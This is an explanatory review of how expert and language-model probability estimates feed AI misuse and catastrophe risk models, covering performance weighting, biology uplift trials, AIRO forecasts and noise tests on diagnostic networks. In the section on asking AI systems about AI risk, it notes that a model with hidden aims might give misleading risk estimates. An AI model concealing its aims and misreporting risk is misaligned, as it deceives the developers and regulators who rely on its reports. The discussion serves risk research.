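The model also gives each expert an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Without it, someone could do well by giving enormous ranges that are accurate but useless. The weights follow the rule

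weight ∝ statistical accuracy × information

and experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight at all. The model chooses the cutoff that gives the pooled estimate the best score. Even if the overconfident expert's information score were twice as high, the careful expert would receive more than 99% of the weight. The pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

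Gaps of this size are common. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert's statistical accuracy was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. Cooke and colleagues later found that about three-quarters of 530 experts failed the accuracy test at the 5% level. Even on panels like these, whose members were selected for their knowledge, equal weighting usually gives most of the weight to people whose ranges are unreliable.

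### The dispute over performance weights

Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of those 33 studies, but this comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to judge the result. A fair test needs questions that played no part in setting the weights. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended the test and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage across 40.

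Cooke replied that testing his method by removing one question at a time is biased against it. For example, two experts might put a coin's chance of heads at 0.8 and 0.2, with a record of equal numbers of heads and tails. They deserve equal weight, and together they give tails a probability of 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining record favours the first expert by four to one, and the weighted probability for the missing tail drops to 0.32. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the test understates the method's accuracy in both cases. The objection is sound, although the example exaggerates the problem by using two experts who are equally wrong in opposite directions. Colson and Cooke add that Lin and Cheng's figures differ widely from those of the model's standard software.

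Cooke defends his score on honesty by arguing that it rewards sets of answers. Over a long series of questions, experts score best by stating what they believe. This doesn't guarantee that honesty is the best strategy on every question, and real panels answer only about ten.

Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the test questions and judged the result on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this strong would have a probability of 0.001. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

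Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower ranges. On average, the pooled estimates in the larger set had a statistical accuracy of 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, but the performance-weighted ranges were much more informative. According to Cooke and colleagues, doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. A modeller who wants a sharp estimate for setting priorities would benefit from the narrower ranges. For a safety limit, the wider ranges from equal weighting may be preferable because the extra width makes them slightly more accurate.

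Critics can also object that the test uses the same combined score that the weights are designed to maximise. Eggstaff and colleagues, whose code Colson and Cooke adapted, used a simpler measure and found that performance weights gave a median closer to the truth than equal weights did in 74% of 75 million predictions. The number of predictions overstates the amount of evidence, because they reuse the questions from a few dozen studies in different combinations.

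Differences between experts may also not last, since someone can score badly because they were tired or unlucky with the questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real people's answers. If the differences were only luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Chance would produce two or three such studies. The researchers estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

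Some experts are reliably better than others, but identifying them from a short test is harder. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights from different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight in at least one set, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions were left out. Economic forecasters have had the same problem, and simple averages of forecasts often match or beat weighted ones because errors in estimating the weights cancel out the benefit of weighting.

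The evidence favours performance weights when there are enough good test questions. Cooke devised the method and co-wrote most of these defences of it, so further tests by other groups would be useful. Those groups would also need to check whether experts who do well on test questions do equally well on the questions that nobody can answer yet, because splitting the test questions can't show this.

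### Finding test questions for AI risk

This last uncertainty matters a great deal for AI risk. A useful test question must have a known answer that the experts haven't seen and draw on the same knowledge as the question in the model. Jackson and colleagues report that few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity well enough to give meaningful estimates. A test on network security or AI benchmarks alone could favour someone who lacks other knowledge the model's question requires, such as how AI systems work or how criminals behave.

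Cooke and colleagues suggest imagining an experiment that would answer the real question if anyone could run it, then looking for similar experiments with unpublished results. For the hospital attack, an analyst might use a trial in which novices try to break into a practice network with an AI system's help, and ask the experts how many will succeed before the results are published. Results from new AI systems appear often, so such questions could be answered within weeks. These questions would cover the technical steps fairly well.

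Other parts of the model are harder to test. Nobody can count how many criminals considered an attack and gave up, or how many attempts AI made possible. Rare events are harder still, because a short test can't check very small probabilities any better than the tournament questions could. Accuracy on common events would have to serve as evidence instead, but someone who can estimate a 30% success rate well may not do as well on events that have never happened.

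Murray and colleagues give their experts equal weight and use simple calibration exercises as practice, which is defensible when so few suitable test questions exist. Modellers could still include the available questions and calculate the risk twice, once with equal weights and once with weights based on performance. If the ranking or the threshold decision differs between the two calculations, it depends on which experts the modellers trust.

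## How accurate the estimates of experts and language models have been

A few expert forecasts about AI can now be checked against what happened, though none of them concerned a catastrophe. Experts underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve on tests and overestimated how much a system with a given test score would help someone carry out a dangerous task. A risk model needs both of these judgements.

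### Test scores that arrived early

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert answered 0.3%. The researchers then asked how their answers would change under 13 assumptions about what AI could do. Assuming an AI system matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in virus experiments, the median expert answered 1.5%.

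Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study reports that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The typical forecast was at least five years too late.

The experts also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. Their median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting around their safeguards and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A modeller could use the ratio between these estimates to decide where protection would help most, but it has not been tested against any outcome.

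The early test result does allow a check on the estimate of 1.5%. An expert's overall probability should be the average of the probabilities with and without the capability, weighted by how likely the capability is:

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Here q is the chance that AI reaches the capability in time, and r is the risk if it doesn't. Since r can't be negative, q can be at most 20%, which is consistent with experts expecting the capability after 2030. Once AI has reached it, an expert with these views should raise the estimate to 1.5%, unless other news gives a reason for a lower one.

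Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters several months after the o3 result. The median forecast for a very similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two panels had different members and defined the outbreak slightly differently, so this doesn't prove that any one person was inconsistent. But a modeller who had relied on the earlier panel's conditional estimate of 1.5% would now have a risk five times higher than the later panel's. People may expect a test score to change the risk greatly, then notice when the score arrives how much else has stayed the same.

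Experts underestimated progress in programming too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

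That jump was smaller than it looks. As a reader commented below the post, the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. The four best earlier systems had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. With 15 problems, a system that can solve a third of such tasks will often score between 20% and 47% by chance. The experts were wrong about the score, but the score is a noisy measure of what the system can do. Stronger evidence of bias comes from the institute's earlier finding that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

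Choosing a different kind of expert might not have made the estimates more accurate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts performed about equally well overall on 38 questions they had answered in 2022.

Modellers can avoid some of this error. The cyber risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* require experts to estimate only what an attacker could do with a system that has reached a given benchmark score, so nobody has to predict when AI will reach it. Estimating what an attacker could do is the harder judgement, and a laboratory trial has now tested such estimates in biology.

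### What novices achieved with an AI system's help

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to work with the internet alone. The other 77 could also use the leading large language models of mid-2025, with the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

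The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did so, and five of the 76 without it. Parry and colleagues had asked their 77 forecasters to predict these figures in advance:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median of superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median of virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
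| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecast for novices with AI was about five times too high, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. If their true success rate were 27%, about 21 of the 77 should have completed the tasks, and the probability of four or fewer doing so would be around one in a million. The forecast for the internet-only group is easier to defend, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

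The trial gives much less information about the ratio. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. The forecasters' ratio of 2.3 lies inside that interval. The trial therefore shows that they expected too many novices to succeed with AI, but not that they were wrong about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances. The virologists' forecasts of both success rates were the worst, but the ratio they implied was the closest to the observed one. Using their estimates would have caused large errors in testing whether the risk exceeded a threshold, but smaller errors in attributing the risk to its causes.

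The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the low rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They had also expected growing human cells to be hard for people without a teacher, but 55% of the internet-only group managed it. Other tasks were much harder than expected. A panel can therefore overestimate the difficulty of some steps in a process and underestimate the difficulty of others.

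The results for single tasks were more favourable to AI. In the cell task, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, and they finished about six days earlier on average. The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A yes-or-no measure of final success misses this partial progress, which could matter if an attacker has more than eight weeks.

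The trial measures one factor in a risk model, a novice's chance of completing laboratory work in a laboratory somebody else has provided. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up equipment, and they did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through to the end. The trial can't show how many people would attempt an attack, how much harm a success would cause, or what AI does for trained biologists, who would notice more of its mistakes. Developers have since released more capable models, and Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst case.

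### From laboratory success to outbreak risk

Three months after the original survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median probability of a major outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nine people raised their estimates, 26 lowered them and 30 made no change.

Forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak under hypothetical results from a repeat of the trial with newer models. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. Increasing the success rate fivefold, from 5% to 25%, only about doubled the estimated risk.

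This makes sense if novices cause only part of it. Let n be the part of the risk that is proportional to novices' success and s the part that doesn't depend on it, both in percentage points. Then

s + n = 0.3 and s + 5n = 0.7

which gives n = 0.1 and s = 0.2. With a tenfold increase in success, the risk should be 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.2%, close to the 1.3% that forecasters gave. Group medians don't have to fit such a formula, so the agreement may be partly luck. It does suggest that the forecasters thought about the risk in a fairly orderly way, and that they attributed about a third of it to the kind of person in the trial.

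The experts agreed far less on the size of the risk. In the original survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Parry and colleagues found little improvement when they picked out the 15 people who had best predicted the trial. The middle half of that group's answers still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. Weighting experts by their performance on such test questions would have changed the estimate only slightly, because people who agreed about what would happen in the laboratory could still disagree about what would follow.

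The range was much narrower in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

### Language models in place of experts

Good expert panels are slow and hard to recruit. For the cyber risk models, the researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed. One ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each, and a full study of this kind takes weeks or months. The researchers therefore used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to produce the estimates for their other eight scenarios. They prompted it to answer as five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds.

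*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compares estimates from human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario. For the probability that a step of the attack succeeds, the simulated experts stayed within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by up to 70%. Estimates of quantities can differ more because they aren't capped at 1, as probabilities are. The human experts also disagreed more with one another about quantities.

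The risk model multiplies these quantities, so differences between the estimates compound. In the ransomware comparison, the increase in total risk due to AI was in some cases more than ten times larger with the human estimates.

The paper calls the language model's answers "more conservative", although they err towards less risk. The term is easy to misread because a conservative estimate in safety engineering usually overstates risk. A regulator would be mistaken to use these answers as a cautious upper bound.

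The language model's estimates could still be closer to the truth than the specialists'. The comparison measures agreement with nine people, and nobody knows the right answers. Human forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI in the biology trial, so the cybersecurity specialists may also have expected too much. But the language model may have missed something that people with practical experience know.

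The language model's ranges are a clearer weakness. The five simulated specialists disagreed less than the human ones did, perhaps because one underlying model produced all their answers. The human estimates left more room for extreme losses as the assumed AI system became more capable, but the simulated estimates did not. Nobody has yet observed what the most capable systems would do, so it is unclear which pattern is more accurate.

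Narrow ranges can even reverse a result. For each quantity, the researchers fit a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

Suppose that without AI there are between 1 and 100 attacks a year, most likely 10. The mean is (1 + 40 + 100) ÷ 6, or 23.5. A language model then estimates that AI raises the most likely number to 12, but gives a range of only 5 to 20. The mean falls by about half, to (5 + 48 + 20) ÷ 6, or about 12, because the range is narrower, even though the model reasoned that AI makes every attacker more active. The researchers believe this effect contributed to two scenarios in which current AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. The language model had also reasoned that AI tools might mislead or slow down some attackers.

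Simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift from an AI system that could solve harder tasks, even though the prompt stated that it could also solve all the easier ones. Human experts made mistakes too. One of the nine gave an estimate three times lower than the value without AI, apparently because they overlooked that value, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

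### How well language models forecast ordinary events

A better test of language models is to have them forecast events whose outcomes will soon be known. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, does this with questions drawn from data series, such as share prices and conflict records, and from prediction platforms, where people forecast events such as elections.

By July 2026, the best AI systems were roughly level with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster on the prediction-platform questions, which no system had done before. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Cassi's system searches for recent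 information, divides each question into smaller ones and combines forecasts from several models, so its ranking does not measure how well a single language model forecasts alone.

The human forecasts in the comparison are out of date because the institute last collected superforecasts in 2024. It estimates statistically how superforecasters would have done on later questions. Even if the results are "statistically indistinguishable", there may be a real difference that the test was too small to detect.

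In other comparisons from the first half of 2026, people forecast more accurately than AI systems. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports Brier scores on prediction-platform questions of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system, where lower is better. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, and its figures are older than the July standings. *FutureEval spring results*, from the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that ten professional forecasters outperformed the best automated systems on 99 questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of several such comparisons, adds that many claims that AI systems match human forecasters rest on questions whose answers were already public. Those answers may have been in the language models' training data.

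The gap is therefore small or gone for questions that settle within months. But these questions, like those in the U.S. intelligence tournament, can't test estimates of the very small probabilities of catastrophes.

### An automated forecast of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website launched in September 2026 that shows the median forecast of four leading language models. At launch, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The website updates the forecasts every week.

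The main question is whether AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. A panel of human experts had answered a similar question in May and June:

| By | AIRO, September 2026 | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Here the language models gave higher risk estimates than people did, whereas in the ransomware scenario they gave lower ones. The direction of the difference depends on the question and possibly on the model, so a modeller can't apply one general correction for optimism or pessimism. The four models also differed from each other. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%, so the choice of model alone can change the expected loss fivefold.

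AIRO also provides conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the best score any AI system will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. A model's forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high when it assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction. In the epidemic study, people answered the same type of question, and their conditional estimates were hard to reconcile with their later unconditional ones. Because AIRO repeats its questions every week, researchers will be able to check whether a model's forecast rises after a high score as its conditional forecast implied.

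### Why 241 similar answers are not 241 pieces of evidence

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers the same question in the same words, and 1,321 answered.

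| | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 4.6 points |
| AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% | 23.0 points |

The language models' estimates varied less than the researchers' partly because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which removes some random variation, while each researcher answered once. Judging by how much the repeated answers varied, single answers from the models would have had a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, still about a quarter of the researchers'. The models' agreement looks weaker as a ratio, because the upper end of their range is 4.5 times the lower end. An expected loss calculated from those two estimates would differ by the same factor.

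The models' agreement is weak evidence that their answers are right, because they are trained on largely overlapping collections of text and developers then adjust their behaviour in similar ways. The text includes surveys of experts and articles about them. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to polls, experts, forecasters or other researchers. If the models' answers mostly reflect an average of what people have written, they would cluster near 10% whether the true risk was 1% or 50%.

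Shared errors limit how much averaging improves the estimates of language models, just as they do for panels of human experts. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average of 241 language models is only as accurate as the average of two independent ones. If the correlation is 0.2, it is as accurate as the average of five. Researchers can't measure the correlation on this question because the outcome is unknown, but they could estimate it on settled questions.

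Newer models agree more closely still. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 for later ones. Better understanding or more shared training data could explain this. Kauk found two patterns that would not be expected if models simply copied published figures. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, estimated higher risks, typically 13% for the most expensive and 7% for the cheapest. Models that reasoned for longer gave almost the same best estimate but a higher upper limit. Neither pattern shows that the estimates are accurate. Kauk suggests testing whether the patterns persist in models trained without the published figures.

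### Asking AI systems about the risks of AI

A language model estimating the risk that people will misuse AI is in much the same position as a human expert. It may know too little about criminals, but its answer doesn't depend on its own trustworthiness. Its estimates of the risk of losing control of AI can depend on it, and the models in Kauk's study named loss of control as the most likely cause of disaster in 88% of their answers. A model with hidden faults or aims that its developers failed to notice might also give misleading estimates of how likely such faults are. Its estimates would then be least reliable when the danger is real. Developers also shape their models' answers about AI and have a commercial interest in them.

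Publishing forecasts creates a slower kind of circularity. Experts read language models' forecasts, and later models are trained on both those forecasts and the experts' revised opinions. A model that searches the web can also find last month's estimate. After a few rounds, people and AI systems might agree closely without having learned anything new about the risk. Human panels can at least record each expert's first answer privately, but a language model can only answer after it has been trained on data that may already include earlier estimates.

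The main reason to use language models anyway is scale. Nine detailed cyber scenarios need thousands of estimates, and no panel will provide that many. A language model can also repeat an estimate under different assumptions, which helps show which inputs matter enough to justify a specialist's time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes automated forecasting as a supplement to human elicitation, which seems the right role for it at present.

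For the cyber models, one cybersecurity specialist checked all the simulated uplift values for implausible ones. This can catch an absurd figure, but it may miss a plausible one that is three times too low, because people who see a number first tend to stay close to it. A better check would be to have specialists estimate a random sample of the inputs without seeing the language model's answers, and then compare the two sets. The sample should include more quantities than probabilities, because the ransomware comparison found the big gaps in quantities. If using the specialists' values instead changes the ranking of hazards or moves a risk across a threshold, the modeller also needs human estimates for the remaining inputs of that kind.

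## Experiments with noisy probabilities in diagnostic networks

Medicine is a good field for measuring how much errors in experts' probabilities matter, because doctors usually learn eventually what was wrong with a patient. Researchers take a working diagnostic network, deliberately add errors to its probabilities and check how well it still identifies the disease. Pradhan and colleagues did this in 1996 and found that the diagnoses got only slightly worse. Later tests mostly support the finding that small errors do little harm, but they also show that the 1996 experiments missed some of the harm from larger errors.

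### Four ways to spoil a network

The liver and bile networks came from a medical knowledge base called CPCS (Computer-based Patient Case Simulation). Its compilers had rated how often each disease leads to each finding, meaning a symptom, sign or test result, on a five-point scale of frequency weights. Henrion and colleagues, in their companion paper on the same experiments, describe how the team turned these weights into a Bayesian network with three kinds of probability:

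- A link probability is the chance that a disease causes a particular finding.
- A leak probability is the chance that the finding appears although none of the diseases in the network caused it.
- A prior probability is how common a disease is before anyone looks at the patient's findings.

If a patient has several diseases, each can independently cause the finding, just as the hospital attackers had two separate ways of getting in. This rule, called a noisy-OR, requires one number per disease instead of one for every combination of diseases.

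The full network had 365 variables, too many for the software of the time, so the researchers extracted three smaller networks with two, three and four diseases and 42, 146 and 245 variables, respectively. They also had too few real patients, so they used the full network to generate artificial ones whose diseases they knew. They revealed each patient's findings in five phases, from complaints that a patient would volunteer, such as abdominal pain, to biopsy results.

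A network's score was the probability it gave to the correct diagnosis, meaning the presence of a disease in patients who had it and its absence in those who did not, averaged over all patients. In the first phase, the three-disease network scored only 0.22. With all the findings available, the average score across the three networks was 0.978.

Pradhan and colleagues then tried four changes:

| Change | Effect on diagnosis |
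|---|---|
| Different tables for turning frequency weights into probabilities | Modest loss, even with extreme differences between tables |
| Random noise in the probabilities | Modest loss, even with large amounts of noise |
| Two levels for diseases and findings (absent, present) instead of four (absent, mild, moderate, severe) | No significant effect |
| Patients with diseases that the network leaves out | Modest loss |

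The two-level result concerns only whether a patient has a disease, not how much harm will follow.

### Noise on the log-odds scale

Noise added directly to a probability can push it below 0 or above 1. It also treats an error of 0.1 as equally serious for a probability of 0.1 and one of 0.5. The researchers avoided both problems by adding the noise to the log-odds:

noisy log-odds = log₁₀(p ÷ (1 − p)) + e

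Here e is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Converting the result back always gives a probability between 0 and 1. At σ = 1, an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by ten. The table shows how far such an error moves two probabilities:

| σ | 0.8 becomes | 0.01 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 or 0.86 | 0.006 or 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.29 or 0.98 | 0.001 or 0.09 |
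| 2 | 0.04 or 0.998 | 0.0001 or 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.004 or 0.9998 | 0.00001 or 0.91 |

Henrion and colleagues added noise separately to the links, leaks and priors, at σ = 1, 2 and 3. For each combination, they made ten noisy versions of each of the three networks, 270 in all. Running the patients through these and the originals took 291,200 runs. Accuracy fell as the noise increased, but only modestly given how large the changes were. Noise in the links reduced accuracy the most overall, although accuracy also dropped sharply at σ = 3 when the noise was in the leaks or priors.

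### How plentiful evidence absorbs errors

Bayes' rule explains much of this robustness. When the findings are independent of one another among patients with the disease, and also among patients without it, each finding multiplies the odds of the disease by a fixed amount:

multiplier = P(finding if the disease is present) ÷ P(finding if it is absent)

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 99. A patient shows five findings that each multiply the odds by 8. The odds rise by a factor of 8⁵, or 32,768, to about 331 to 1, which is a probability of 99.7%. If the experts' multipliers are all half as large as they should be, the odds rise by a factor of only 4⁵, or 1,024. The final odds are then 32 times too low, but the probability is still 91%, and a doctor would still make the same diagnosis.

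With fewer findings, the same error does more damage:

| Number of findings | Probability with multipliers of 8 | Probability with multipliers of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 39% | 14% |
| 3 | 84% | 39% |
| 4 | 98% | 72% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 91% |

After three findings, the disease is likely under the correct multipliers but unlikely under the halved ones. Precision matters most for such patients, whose findings are suggestive but inconclusive.

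Random noise does less harm than a consistent bias, such as halving all five multipliers, because random errors partly cancel out. If each multiplier is independently twice or half its true size, the typical error in their product is a factor of about 4.7, compared with 32 when all five are halved. Underestimating the product by a factor of 4.7 would lower the probability of the diagnosis only from 99.7% to 98.6%. Henrion and colleagues likewise note that the correct probabilities in their tests were often close to 0 or 1, where noise barely changes them.

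They also explain why noise in the links and noise in the leaks caused opposite mistakes. With a link of 0.8 and a leak of 0.1, a finding appears in 82% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, so its multiplier is 8.2. Noise at σ = 1 changes the multiplier as follows:

| Noise in | Probability one standard deviation lower | Probability one standard deviation higher | Geometric mean of the two multipliers |
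|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 3.6 | 9.8 | 5.9 |
| Leak | 73 | 1.7 | 11.2 |

Noise in the links therefore weakens the evidence on average, so the network misses diseases that patients have, while noise in the leaks strengthens the evidence and causes false alarms. The experiments showed this pattern. Link noise lowered the average probability assigned to diseases that were present from its noise-free value of 0.73, but had no detectable effect on the score for absent diseases, which was 0.97 without noise. Leak noise did the reverse at σ = 1 and σ = 2.

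### What the average score hid

The scoring method also made the networks look more robust than they were. Henrion and colleagues give the example of patients who have a 70% chance of a disease. One network always answers 70%. Another answers 100% for half of these patients and 40% for the rest, at random. Both get the same average score:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

But a doctor who treats every patient with a probability above 50% would treat all of them with the steady network and only half with the erratic one. The Brier score does distinguish the two networks, at 0.21 for the steady one and 0.30 for the erratic one. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can give a noisy network a better score for departing from the correct probabilities.

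Onisko and Druzdzel raise further objections in *Impact of Quality of Bayesian Network Parameters on Accuracy*. An average can stay the same while the results for individual patients change, a point they credit to Coupé and van der Gaag. A doctor also needs to know how probable the true disease is compared with the alternatives. If its probability falls from 60% to 45%, it is still the leading diagnosis when the next candidate has 20%, but not when the next candidate has 50%. Real experts also tend to give probabilities that are too extreme, so their errors aren't purely random.

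The amount of noise is another problem. Kipersztok and Wang (2001) argue in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities* that results from log-odds noise may be valid only while the noisy values form a single cluster. For a probability of 0.8, Henrion and colleagues' plots show one cluster up to σ = 0.5, but at σ = 1 and above the values gather near 0 and 1. All the noise levels in the 1996 tests were therefore above the range that Kipersztok and Wang consider informative. In their preliminary tests on three networks for diagnosing faults in aircraft systems, some networks were more sensitive than earlier work had suggested.

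Onisko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the 1996 noise test on Hepar II, a liver disease network with 70 variables and a database of 699 real patients. As the noise increased, the average probability the network assigned to the patient's true disease rose. Random errors can't add information to a network, so the measure was misleading. The likely reason is that log-odds noise makes rare diseases look more common. If an error is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds by ten, a probability of 1% becomes either 9.2% or 0.1%, which average 4.6%. For one patient they followed individually, the ranking of the 11 possible diseases changed as noise increased.

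They then counted how often the most probable disease was the correct one, using Hepar II and seven smaller medical networks. Noise reduced accuracy in all eight, but the loss was minimal below about σ = 0.2, which corresponds to multiplying or dividing the odds by 1.6. The lowest noise level the 1996 team tested was σ = 1.0, five times as high.

The direction of the errors also affected accuracy. The researchers imitated overconfident experts by making the smallest probability in each set smaller and the largest larger, and underconfident experts by moving the probabilities closer together. In every network, overconfidence reduced accuracy the least, random noise reduced it more, and underconfidence reduced it the most. A likely explanation is that overconfidence exaggerates the evidence but still favors the same disease, while underconfidence removes differences that the diagnosis depends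 on.

Some probabilities also need more careful estimates than others. In Hepar II, noise in the probabilities for laboratory tests did the most damage, and noise in those for the diseases themselves also mattered. Doctors rely heavily on laboratory results to tell diseases apart, so errors in the laboratory test probabilities have more effect than errors in those for medical history.

Henrion and colleagues saw their findings as support for qualitative schemes, which replace exact probabilities with orders of magnitude or only the direction of an effect. In an earlier test on machine faults, an order-of-magnitude scheme had performed about as well as a numerical network when the faults were rare. The 2024 study does not settle whether qualitative schemes can match numerical ones in general, but it suggests that networks depend more on their numbers than most modellers believe.

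Henrion and colleagues also concluded that choosing the right diseases, findings and connections matters more than using precise numbers. That is plausible, but *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure* describes it as a popular belief that had received little systematic testing.

### Small probabilities and false zeros

An error of one percentage point is usually harmless for a probability of 30% but can be serious for one of 1%. Suppose a finding appears in 80% of patients with a disease. If it also appears in 1% of other patients, it multiplies the odds of disease by 80. If the true figure is 2%, the multiplier is only 40. Raising the figure from 30% to 31% would lower the multiplier from 2.7 to 2.6.

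Adding noise to a diagnostic network's probabilities can make it much less accurate. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (Ng and Abramson, 2013) describes a study, presented in 1990, of a network for 63 diseases of the lymph system. The researchers added noise directly to Pathfinder's probabilities and tested it on 60 classic cases. Noise with a standard deviation of half a percentage point lowered the share of correct diagnoses from 98.3% to 90.0%. At five percentage points, the share fell to 70.7%.

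These results surprised the researchers, since most decision models tolerate small errors. They repeated the test with noise in the log-odds and left every probability of exactly 0 or 1 unchanged. At the highest level of normally distributed noise, σ = 0.25, Pathfinder still got 90.3% right. Noise of this size moves a probability of 50% by about six percentage points, which is comparable to the five points of direct noise. Near 0 and 1 it makes much smaller changes, which explains why it reduced accuracy so much less.

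Ng and Abramson concluded that Pathfinder is robust, but their noise was mild. They used natural logarithms, so one standard deviation (σ = 0.25) multiplies or divides the odds by only 1.28. Even this noise lowered accuracy by eight percentage points, whereas the liver and bile networks seemed to withstand tenfold changes. However, the two tests used different measures, and Pathfinder chooses among many more diseases, so more of its diagnoses can be close.

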